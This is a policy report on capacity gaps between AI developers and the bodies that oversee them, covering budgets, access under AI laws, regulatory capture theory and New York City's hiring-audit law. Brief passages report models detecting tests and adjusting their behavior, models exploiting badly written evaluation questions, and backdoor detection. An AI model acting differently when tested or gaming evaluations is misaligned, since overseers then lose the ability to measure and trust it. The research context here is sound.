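# Capacity gaps between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

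## Who oversees AI developers, and what do they lack?

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models or systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An overseer is any body that sets, checks or enforces requirements on these companies, such as a city, a government testing institute, a regulator, a standards committee or an outside auditor. Overseers usually have fewer people, less money for legal work and less technical expertise than developers, and this difference is the capacity gap.

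This section is about the design of the institutions that oversee AI companies, and it considers the abilities of AI models only where they make a company harder to check. A related literature asks whether people can supervise AI models that may come to outmatch them, and the two questions are easily confused. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, ranks six oversight arrangements by how far the AI system's abilities exceed the overseer's. Rost argues that disclosure stops working as a remedy near the top of the ranking, where recent models can detect a test and adjust their behavior. But Rost concedes that one cannot tell from six cases whether the models' abilities cause the trouble or whether the institutions at that end are simply weaker by design.

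### The kinds of overseer

Local governments have no say over how a company trains a model. They can refuse to buy a product or attach conditions to the purchase, and they can regulate some uses of AI within their own limits. They also grant or refuse the land-use permits that a data center developer needs. (That term always means a company that builds data centers; "developer" alone means a company that builds AI.)

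An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, usually without power to compel companies. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such an institute can report its findings to ministers, agencies or the public, but it cannot stop a model's release.

Regulators can compel companies to provide information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic an investigative demand for information on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Some regulators have stronger powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025,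 and according to Rost, it can issue recalls, require new labeling, and withdraw permission to sell.

Standards bodies work through committees that often include company employees, and they cannot punish anyone. Their influence comes from the legal effect of the standards they write. In the European Union, a firm that follows a harmonized standard, meaning a technical standard that the EU has officially referenced, is presumed to comply with the law.

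Third-party auditors, who belong to neither the developer nor the government, test a developer's models or check its practices. What they may see and publish depends on their contract with the developer. The terms do not always favor the larger party. Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose Anthropic to uncapped liability for certain claims by third parties.

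### Capacity, authority and access

The capacity gap is a shortage of staff, legal budget and technical expertise. Oversight bodies may have too few people for the number of firms, filings or models, and too little money for lawyers, expert witnesses and contested cases that can last years. Technical expertise is the ability to judge claims about a model. Even an agency with several hundred staff may employ nobody who can tell whether a safety test was hard enough to be informative.

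An overseer that closed all three gaps could still fail if it lacked authority or access. Authority is the legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties, as opposed to the capacity to use that power. Access is what an overseer may see and test, such as a model, internal documents or staff, and for how long.

An oversight body can have authority over a tool but lack the access needed to verify it. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court had authority over the use of COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from treating its score as decisive. But it could not verify the tool's method because the method was a trade secret, not because experts were scarce. According to Rost, any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed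 the tool if given access.

An agency can have a clear public mission and still lack access to AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the agency still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, though the Anthropic model was markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

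Laws on advanced AI vary widely in the authority and access they grant. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026, focusing mainly on systems that a company uses only internally, for instance to speed up its own research.

| Law or bill | What the overseer gets | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed reports when a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and go into many products) reaches the market; reports of serious incidents at any stage | For internal systems, most of what lies behind a high-level safety framework |
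| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | The test data behind the summaries; which internal systems each developer has |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on request | Any company the regulator does not already know to ask |

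The federal bill offers the deepest access of the four, letting a regulator demand everything. That access can still be worth little, because the regulator has no sign that there is anything to demand when a system never leaves the company, and the bill's enforcement powers apply only once a system is released externally. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." This is a form of information asymmetry, in which the overseen party knows facts that the overseer needs and cannot easily check. Other industries have the same problem, but their regulators get information earlier. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must send the FDA their trial protocols before testing begins.

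Independence and political will are also separate from capacity. An auditor that depends on the developer's fees may have expert staff and generous access and still lack independence. Political will is the readiness of the people in charge to use their powers and pay for that use. It is harder to separate from capacity than the other conditions are, because it determines the budget. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its assigned work on advanced AI, and puts its funding at about $15 million. The larger sum is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The government buys many of those jets, so it has the money, and CAISI's capacity gap reflects a government decision about how to spend it.

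### What the developers have

Anthropic's filings for a stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 made a leading developer's accounts public for the first time. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a further $16.8 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged over two months.

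Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many public agencies are larger, but Anthropic spends more on each employee. Its personnel expenses, including stock awards, were $3.15 billion for the half year. Dividing that by the September headcount gives almost $600,000 per employee, or about $1.2 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, since the company had fewer employees in the spring.

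OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) calculates that their average salary was roughly £794,000, or about £2.3 million each with share awards and other benefits included. Both companies' averages cover all staff, including sales teams as well as researchers, so neither measures technical pay alone. Still, government pay is much lower. IFP's estimate for CAISI assumed a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and about $350,000 per technical employee with overheads. Even before converting pounds to dollars, the average salary at OpenAI's British arm is four times that federal salary.

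Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on people. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, 70 percent of which, by value, the company cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. By Tully's figures, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments against these commitments. Companies seldom publish what they spend on lawyers, so cash has to serve as a rough guide to how long a developer could keep up a legal fight. By that measure, the cost of any single case is negligible.

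### Why a ratio of budgets misleads

An overseer needs enough capacity to check claims about a model, which costs far less than building the model. Anthropic's revenue for six months is more than a thousand times CAISI's funding for a year, but that ratio is almost useless for judging whether CAISI has enough capacity.

IFP's costing sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or somewhat under $6 million of the $84 million total. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every three hours in the first half of 2026, though much of its spending goes to serving customers, which overseers don't have to do. If IFP's estimate is anywhere near right, the gap in computing hardly matters for oversight.

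Some parts of checking take a lot of skilled work, though. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to try many set-ups around it, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or exploited a badly written question. IFP regards detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger, as an open research problem that could occupy many more people than its budget provides. Overseers run short of skilled people's time, and they have to hire those people in the same market as the developers.

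A developer's wealth seems to matter when it competes directly with its overseer, as in hiring, in a lawsuit or on a committee, because what one side can spend changes what the other needs. Reading a safety report takes the same number of competent people whether the company that wrote it earns $1 billion or $50 billion. A ratio of the two sides' budgets doesn't distinguish between these situations.

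It also assumes one overseer per developer. In October 2026 Anthropic had to satisfy the securities regulator reviewing its prospectus and respond to an FTC demand for information, on top of meeting its duties under California and EU law. Each of these bodies wants something different, and the company must find people to answer all of them. Total headcount therefore overstates a developer's capacity to deal with overseers, since most of the 5,300 build or sell products and never meet a regulator. But the overseers don't automatically benefit from this, because each sees only its own part of the company, and they can act as one large overseer only if the law lets them share what they learn. Overseers also have other companies to watch. The work that IFP costed for CAISI, for example, covers open and proprietary models, both American and foreign.

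### Measuring the gap

Four narrower measures describe a gap better than a budget ratio does, and each suits a different kind of overseer.

Staff per supervised firm is the number of people who work on supervision divided by the number of firms they supervise. This measure fits regulators and inspectorates best. The number of firms can be unknown. Kwon and Casper observe, for example, that SB 53 set up no registration system to identify the developers it covers, whereas New York's law requires them to register.

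Safety institutes and auditors often lack time. Time allowed per test is the number of days an overseer has with a model before the developer releases it or the report is due. Extra days do not make up for shallow access. The measure also works poorly for systems in internal use, because a company may change them continuously and a finding may no longer hold a few days later.

Share of seats is the fraction of a committee's members who work for the companies its decisions will bind. It is the natural measure for standards bodies, where the two sides compete directly, but it can understate a company's influence because a member who has time to write the first draft has more say than one vote.

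Cases opened per year counts investigations, formal demands and enforcement actions by a regulator or a city. The FTC's demand to Anthropic counts as one, although it establishes no wrongdoing. This measure is the hardest of the four to interpret, because a low number may mean that companies are obeying the law, that the overseer has no staff free to investigate, or that its leaders do not want to investigate. Staff per supervised firm helps distinguish these explanations. If a body has plenty of staff for each firm and still opens no cases, either the firms are obeying the law or the obstacle is something that hiring will not fix.

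## How does a shortage of staff, money or expertise let a developer shape the outcome?

A shortage of staff, money or expertise affects a decision only when it makes the overseer act differently, for instance by accepting a figure it cannot check or dropping a case it cannot afford. Staff size alone does not determine how strict an agency's rules are. Economists and legal scholars worked out most of the ways a shortage can affect decisions by studying railroads, utilities and banks, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

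### Relying on the company's own information

Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982) sets out the standard model of regulation under information asymmetry. In the model, a regulator sets the terms on which a monopoly operates, but only the monopoly knows its costs. A monopoly with low costs therefore has a reason to claim that they are high, to get more generous terms.

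Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator wants a firm to run ten safety tests and has to cover the firm's costs. Each test costs either $1 million or $2 million, and only the firm knows which. To guarantee all ten tests, the regulator must pay $20 million, which leaves a low-cost firm with a $10 million profit. Economists call this profit an information rent.

The regulator can shrink the rent by asking less of any firm that claims high costs, say six tests for $12 million. A low-cost firm would now gain only $6 million by lying, so the regulator can get ten tests from it for $16 million. But if the firm's costs are high, the public gets six tests instead of ten. Because the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs, the public either pays more or is less safe, even without any bribery or lobbying.

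AI regulators don't usually pay developers to run tests, but they do have to decide which tests are feasible. A company that says a test would delay a release by months may be right. A regulator that can't check the claim is likely to settle for a requirement that the company could meet even if the claim were true.

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) models an agency between the legislature and the firm that sometimes discovers the firm's true costs. When it does, the firm will offer the agency anything up to the value of its information rent, the extra profit it earns because the legislature doesn't know those costs, to keep quiet. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, class this among the models of implicit bribery. The model implies that hiring experts to fix a shortage of expertise can also give the firm more reason to buy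 the agency's silence, because an agency can only hide what it has discovered.

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) describes how a firm can shape regulation without bribing anyone. The agency can learn about a complex field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the field, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will exploit the results, and the agency then has even less to learn from.

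This doesn't have to happen in every technical field. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation generates outweighs the problem. Drug companies must give the regulator trial data before they can sell a new product, but most AI developers face no such requirement.

Evidence on how this works in AI policy comes mainly from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States, in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

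In nine of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to companies' control over information. For example, OpenAI chose to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies claimed to have no information about labor practices at the firms that supply their training data. Interviewees also said companies told officials about hand-picked examples of responsible use, which made regulation seem less necessary.

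### Letting the company draft the rule or the test

Writing a test for a dangerous capability involves choosing the tasks, deciding how hard to push the model and setting a passing score. A developer has often done this already for its own purposes. An overseer without the experts to start from scratch can save months by adapting the company's version, which suits what the company already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices. These companies would then avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors had to catch up.

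Experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other route, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They cited the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules from that year for managing the risks of more capable models. Some thought such documents had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A company's draft may be the best one available, but an overseer without experts cannot tell whether it is.

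If a law leaves a key term open, a company can also end up deciding part of what the law means after it has passed. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws on advanced AI cover systems that a company uses "extensively" inside its own business but don't define the word. Under the EU's rules, a company must reassess certain models when their capabilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material. A well-staffed regulator could publish its own definition and challenge companies that stretched the term. Similar problems arise on standards committees, where company employees often have the most time for drafting.

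The former staffer also said that companies like to argue over technical details. Companies know the details better and can produce new figures faster than anyone else, so an official who agrees to argue on that basis starts at a disadvantage. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

### Avoiding expensive cases

A developer can also weaken a law without changing its text, by making it take more work to enforce. Suppose an agency has 20 staff-years a year to oversee 50 firms. Each case takes two staff-years, so the agency can bring ten cases a year, and each case ends in a $15 million fine. If the agency picks firms at random and always catches a violation when it looks, a violator has a one in five chance of being fined, which makes its expected penalty $3 million.

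Now suppose that well-funded defendants contest every request for documents and hire their own experts, so that a case takes eight staff-years. The agency can bring only 2.5 cases a year on average. The chance of paying falls to one in twenty, and the expected penalty to $750,000. In general:

expected penalty = fine × staff-years available ÷ (staff-years per case × number of firms)

A firm that could gain $2 million by breaking the rule would previously have expected to lose money by doing so, but would now expect a substantial profit. To restore the old deterrent, the agency would need 80 staff-years instead of 20, or the legislature would have to raise the fine to $60 million.

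It is pessimistic to assume that the agency picks firms at random. If it knew which firms were breaking the rule, and only five were, it could still prosecute half of them each year at the higher cost, so each would expect to pay $7.5 million. Good information can make up for a lack of staff, at least while violations are rare. Once 19 firms are breaking the rule, each expects to pay slightly less than $2 million, and breaking it becomes worthwhile for all of them.

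The example also treats all firms alike. If only one of the 50 can afford the expensive defense, the agency could spend eight staff-years on that firm and collect $15 million in fines, or spend them on four others and collect $60 million. An agency that wants a good record of cases and fines will probably leave the rich firm alone, unless that firm does so much harm that the agency's leaders are willing to give up the other cases.

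Wei and colleagues interviewed grantmakers at a technology foundation, who gave a real example of weak enforcement. Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race. The grantmakers said companies had broken long-standing rules for as much as ten years because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening and didn't have the capacity" to apply those rules online. Each year without enforcement made the lack of it seem more normal. This account comes from a single interview and concerns one company, and a lack of political will could have produced the same result.

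### Too much material to read

American agencies must consider all the submissions they receive on a proposed rule. A company with a large legal department can easily add hundreds of pages, which agency staff then have to read. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argues that interest groups exploit this duty. According to Kwak's summary of the argument in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), they overwhelm regulators with complex information to get the policies they want.

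Two studies of American rulemaking fit the idea that business has an advantage at this stage. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared comments on proposed federal rules with the changes that agencies then made. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters asked for, and showed no similar tendency with other groups. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air pollutants from an earlier stage. Industry sent most of the formal comments and also had far more informal contact with the agency before the public saw a draft.

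Neither pattern proves that volume wore the agencies down. Businesses may have sent better evidence or pointed out real mistakes. A banking case shows that the side with more letters can lose. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules that would let those banks escape more state laws. According to Kwak, it received more than 2,700 comment letters. The vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the proposals. The agency made some changes but kept the proposals' central point.

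There is little sign that flooding has affected AI policy much. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, noting that many companies had commented on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. However, most AI rules were still at an early stage in 2024, and companies have more reason to send long submissions when a rule will be binding.

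### Coming to share the industry's view

Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators come to see the world as the industry does, without any bribe or promised job. People tend to trust those they see as part of their own group, adopt the opinions of those with higher status, and listen to those they know socially. Laboratory experiments support parts of this. In one, participants offered more money in a bargaining game to people whom researchers had labeled "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz.

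A shortage of expertise probably makes the problem worse. Kwak notes that status has the most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves. An official who can read a model's test results has less need to rely on the presenter's reputation.

Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the company's existing regulator. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already feel strongly about protecting the environment. Regulators who expect to work in the industry later have a further reason to identify with it.

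Experts brought up the influence of status in seven of the 17 interviews on AI policy. They described company executives who dismissed outside critics as old and out of touch, and politicians who wanted to be seen with a famous chief executive. But nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with banks.

Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes. An official who comes to agree with a company may have been swayed by its prestige or convinced by its arguments, and the record will usually look the same either way.

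### Lobbying and election spending

Companies can also appeal to politicians who have authority over the overseer. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want from politicians, and that governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. In return, the industry provides votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. Stigler put the cost of American limits on oil imports at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American at the time. That was too little for most voters to study the matter, but the oil companies had a strong incentive to do so.

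Stigler also looked at state limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farms had trucks, roads were better, and railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to them. These factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that served only one railroad station to carry 14,000 pounds, but allowed half that for trucks that competed with the railroads by serving two or more stations.

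If Stigler is right, a bigger staff will not help much. He thought it pointless to scold commissioners for favoring an industry, because their political supporters rewarded it. His remedy was to change that political support. But according to a reassessment published on ProMarket fifty years after his article, Stigler overclaims, starting with his most famous line, that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation.

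The number of people lobbying the US government on AI issues grew by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to counts that Wei and colleagues cite. They also report that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry. Also in 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

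Such counts measure lobbying effort, and lobbying can fail or be offset by opposing lobbying. It can still determine how much capacity an overseer has, because legislators set the overseer's budget.

### How to tell whether capture has happened

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the possibility that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors, the danger that early writers on capture had in mind.

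Later research is more accusatory. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies' influence is a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The university compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show that companies are trying to influence policy, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed it.

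Carpenter and Moss object that writers on regulatory capture allege it more often than they demonstrate it. Such writers often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that an interested observer expected this to happen.

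They set three requirements for anyone alleging capture. The first is to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could show the account is wrong. The second is to show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. The third is to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough.

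The first part is already difficult for AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who values innovation most and someone who values fairness most could disagree about whether the same weak rule hurt the public.

A record that looks friendly to industry can have several other causes. The overseer may sincerely agree with the industry, for example. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians long blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain. Moss and Carpenter describe later research that found no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

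Political leaders may also lack the will to enforce the law, or want conflicting things from an agency. In American mine safety, changes in political leadership and public attention affected enforcement beyond the effect of the industry's influence. The agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 became a well-known example of regulatory capture, but voters and elected legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry, and the legislators had given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

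More lawyers would not help if the overseer lacks the authority to act, as it would under the proposed federal AI bill for systems that a developer uses only internally.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases, because industries don't usually document their intentions. Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012) proposes a lower bar for health, safety and environmental policy. Under it, an agency that consistently adopts what the companies it regulates propose is presumed captured, because it is failing to take a precautionary approach. That pattern seems a reasonable ground for an investigation, but treating it as proof of capture would condemn an agency that agreed with an industry because the industry was right.

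The choice of standard matters because people draw large conclusions from capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape any rules meant to constrain them, and gives this as one reason to rely on existing general law instead of new laws for AI. Carpenter and Moss argue that capture justifies scrapping regulation only when it is so strong that the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They suspect that weaker capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it should, is much more common. They also point out that companies can use their influence to get rid of rules, so a lack of regulation may itself result from capture.

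A capacity gap can distort decisions even without capture under any of these definitions. In the ten-safety-test example, the regulator got a worse deal although the firm only kept its costs private. Looking at where an overseer is lenient can help show whether a shortage is to blame. An agency short of experts is likely to be firm about things it can check easily, such as a missed filing deadline, and lenient about things it can't, such as the quality of a safety test. If it also overlooks missed deadlines, the cause is more likely to be a lack of will or authority.

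## What happens when a city has to police or buy AI systems?

New York City passed one of the first American laws on AI in hiring, and state auditors and academics have since studied how well it works. Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers that use hiring software, not to the vendors that sell it. Many of these employers probably know little more about AI than the city does. But only the employer knows which software it uses and how heavily its managers rely on the results, so the city still has less information than the employers it oversees.

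### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." An employer may screen candidates for jobs or promotions with such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

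The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them, the auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The result is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

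The fine is up to $500 for the first day of a violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later day. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500, but only if someone noticed the violation.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for noticing violations. It also licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces rules on matters such as debt collection and delivery workers' pay. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then ran the department, told the City Council that it "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the city had provided no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

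### How the rules narrowed

The Council did not define "substantially assist," so the department had to. It published drafts in September and December 2022. It also postponed enforcement from January to April 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023) reports. The final rule did not take effect until July 2023.

Under the final rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that ranks applicants by combining a software score with an interview needs an audit if the score counts for 51 percent, but not if the two count equally, even though the software then affects the ranking almost as much. If a recruiter glances at the score and then forms an overall impression, there are no fixed weights, and an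 outsider would struggle to show that the score mattered most.

Another late change let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often meant Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

The department's notice says that employers, employment agencies, law firms, software makers and advocacy groups commented on the drafts, but does not say who asked for which change. Many speakers at a January 2023 hearing addressed the narrowed definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). Groves and colleagues later analyzed the public comments. According to the summary of their work in *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped keep the law's focus on race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age.

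This is better evidence of industry influence than most in AI policy, but it falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Ray and Paretti (2022) noted that the first draft already limited coverage to tools that settle a decision or change a conclusion, so the department may have wanted a narrow rule before the formal comments arrived. Some later changes also went against employers. The final version broadened the definition of AI and required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out because their sex or race was unknown.

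### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, describes the review's methods and findings. DCI sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints by telephone and rechecked some of the department's work.

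The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because some never reached it. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's general hotline didn't get through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who receive no notice usually can't tell that software rejected them. Complaints are therefore least likely to expose the employers that ignore the law completely.

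The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the data they used, the independence of the people who did them and how companies posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on these, so some may not be violations. Lack of access probably doesn't explain the difference, since the companies had published the material under review.

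A lack of expertise explains it better, but the department had help available. Its reviewers did not use its enforcement workbook. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had advised on the rules in 2022 and 2023, but the department did not consult it when judging possible violations. Asking colleagues for help takes some staff time but is far less expensive than hiring a team of statisticians.

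The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part, promising to consult the technology office and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

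### A larger department in 2026

The department's finances improved under Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026. His commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) put the department's budget at about $78.5 million, with 409 of its 561 authorized positions filled. The city plans to add 181 positions by fiscal year 2029 at a cost of $17.9 million, or about $99,000 each. That is roughly half the salary IFP assumed for technical staff at CAISI, so the department may find it easier to hire investigators than machine learning experts.

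More capacity has already produced results elsewhere in the department. Its new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. A city agency can evidently take on a large technology company when it has good analysts and a law they can apply to the company's records.

It is less clear that oversight of hiring tools will benefit. Levine's testimony discussed the department's new rules and cases at length but did not mention Local Law 144. In November 2026, however, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed automated decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

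The department's newest AI proposal would be much easier to police. It would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and offer them a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A customer who asks for a person and can't get one knows immediately and can complain.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for the audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires, and found 13 of each. An employer largely decides for itself whether its software meets the law's definition, and outsiders can't see how it decided. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, that the law does not cover its tool, or that it uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," and they did not conclude that all the other employers were breaking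 the law.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organizations. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one, though more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. Much of that software includes automated screening, but nobody knows how much of it the law covers.

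In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent. Both figures may be too favorable, because an employer with bad results has more reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

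Many of the audits also had basic faults. In 86 percent, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the most-selected one. Some auditors used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants, which gives every group about the same results regardless of what the real tool does.

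Missing information about applicants was even more common, and it can greatly change the results. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 52 of 119 Pacific Islander applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.85. It also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Pacific Islanders and the tool rejected every one, the true ratio would be 0.27. If it selected all 250, Pacific Islanders would become the most-selected group, and the ratio for white applicants would fall from 1 to 0.63.

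Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the real audits that gave enough information, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. An audit with many unknown applicants cannot show that a tool is fair.

### How much of the failure was capacity?

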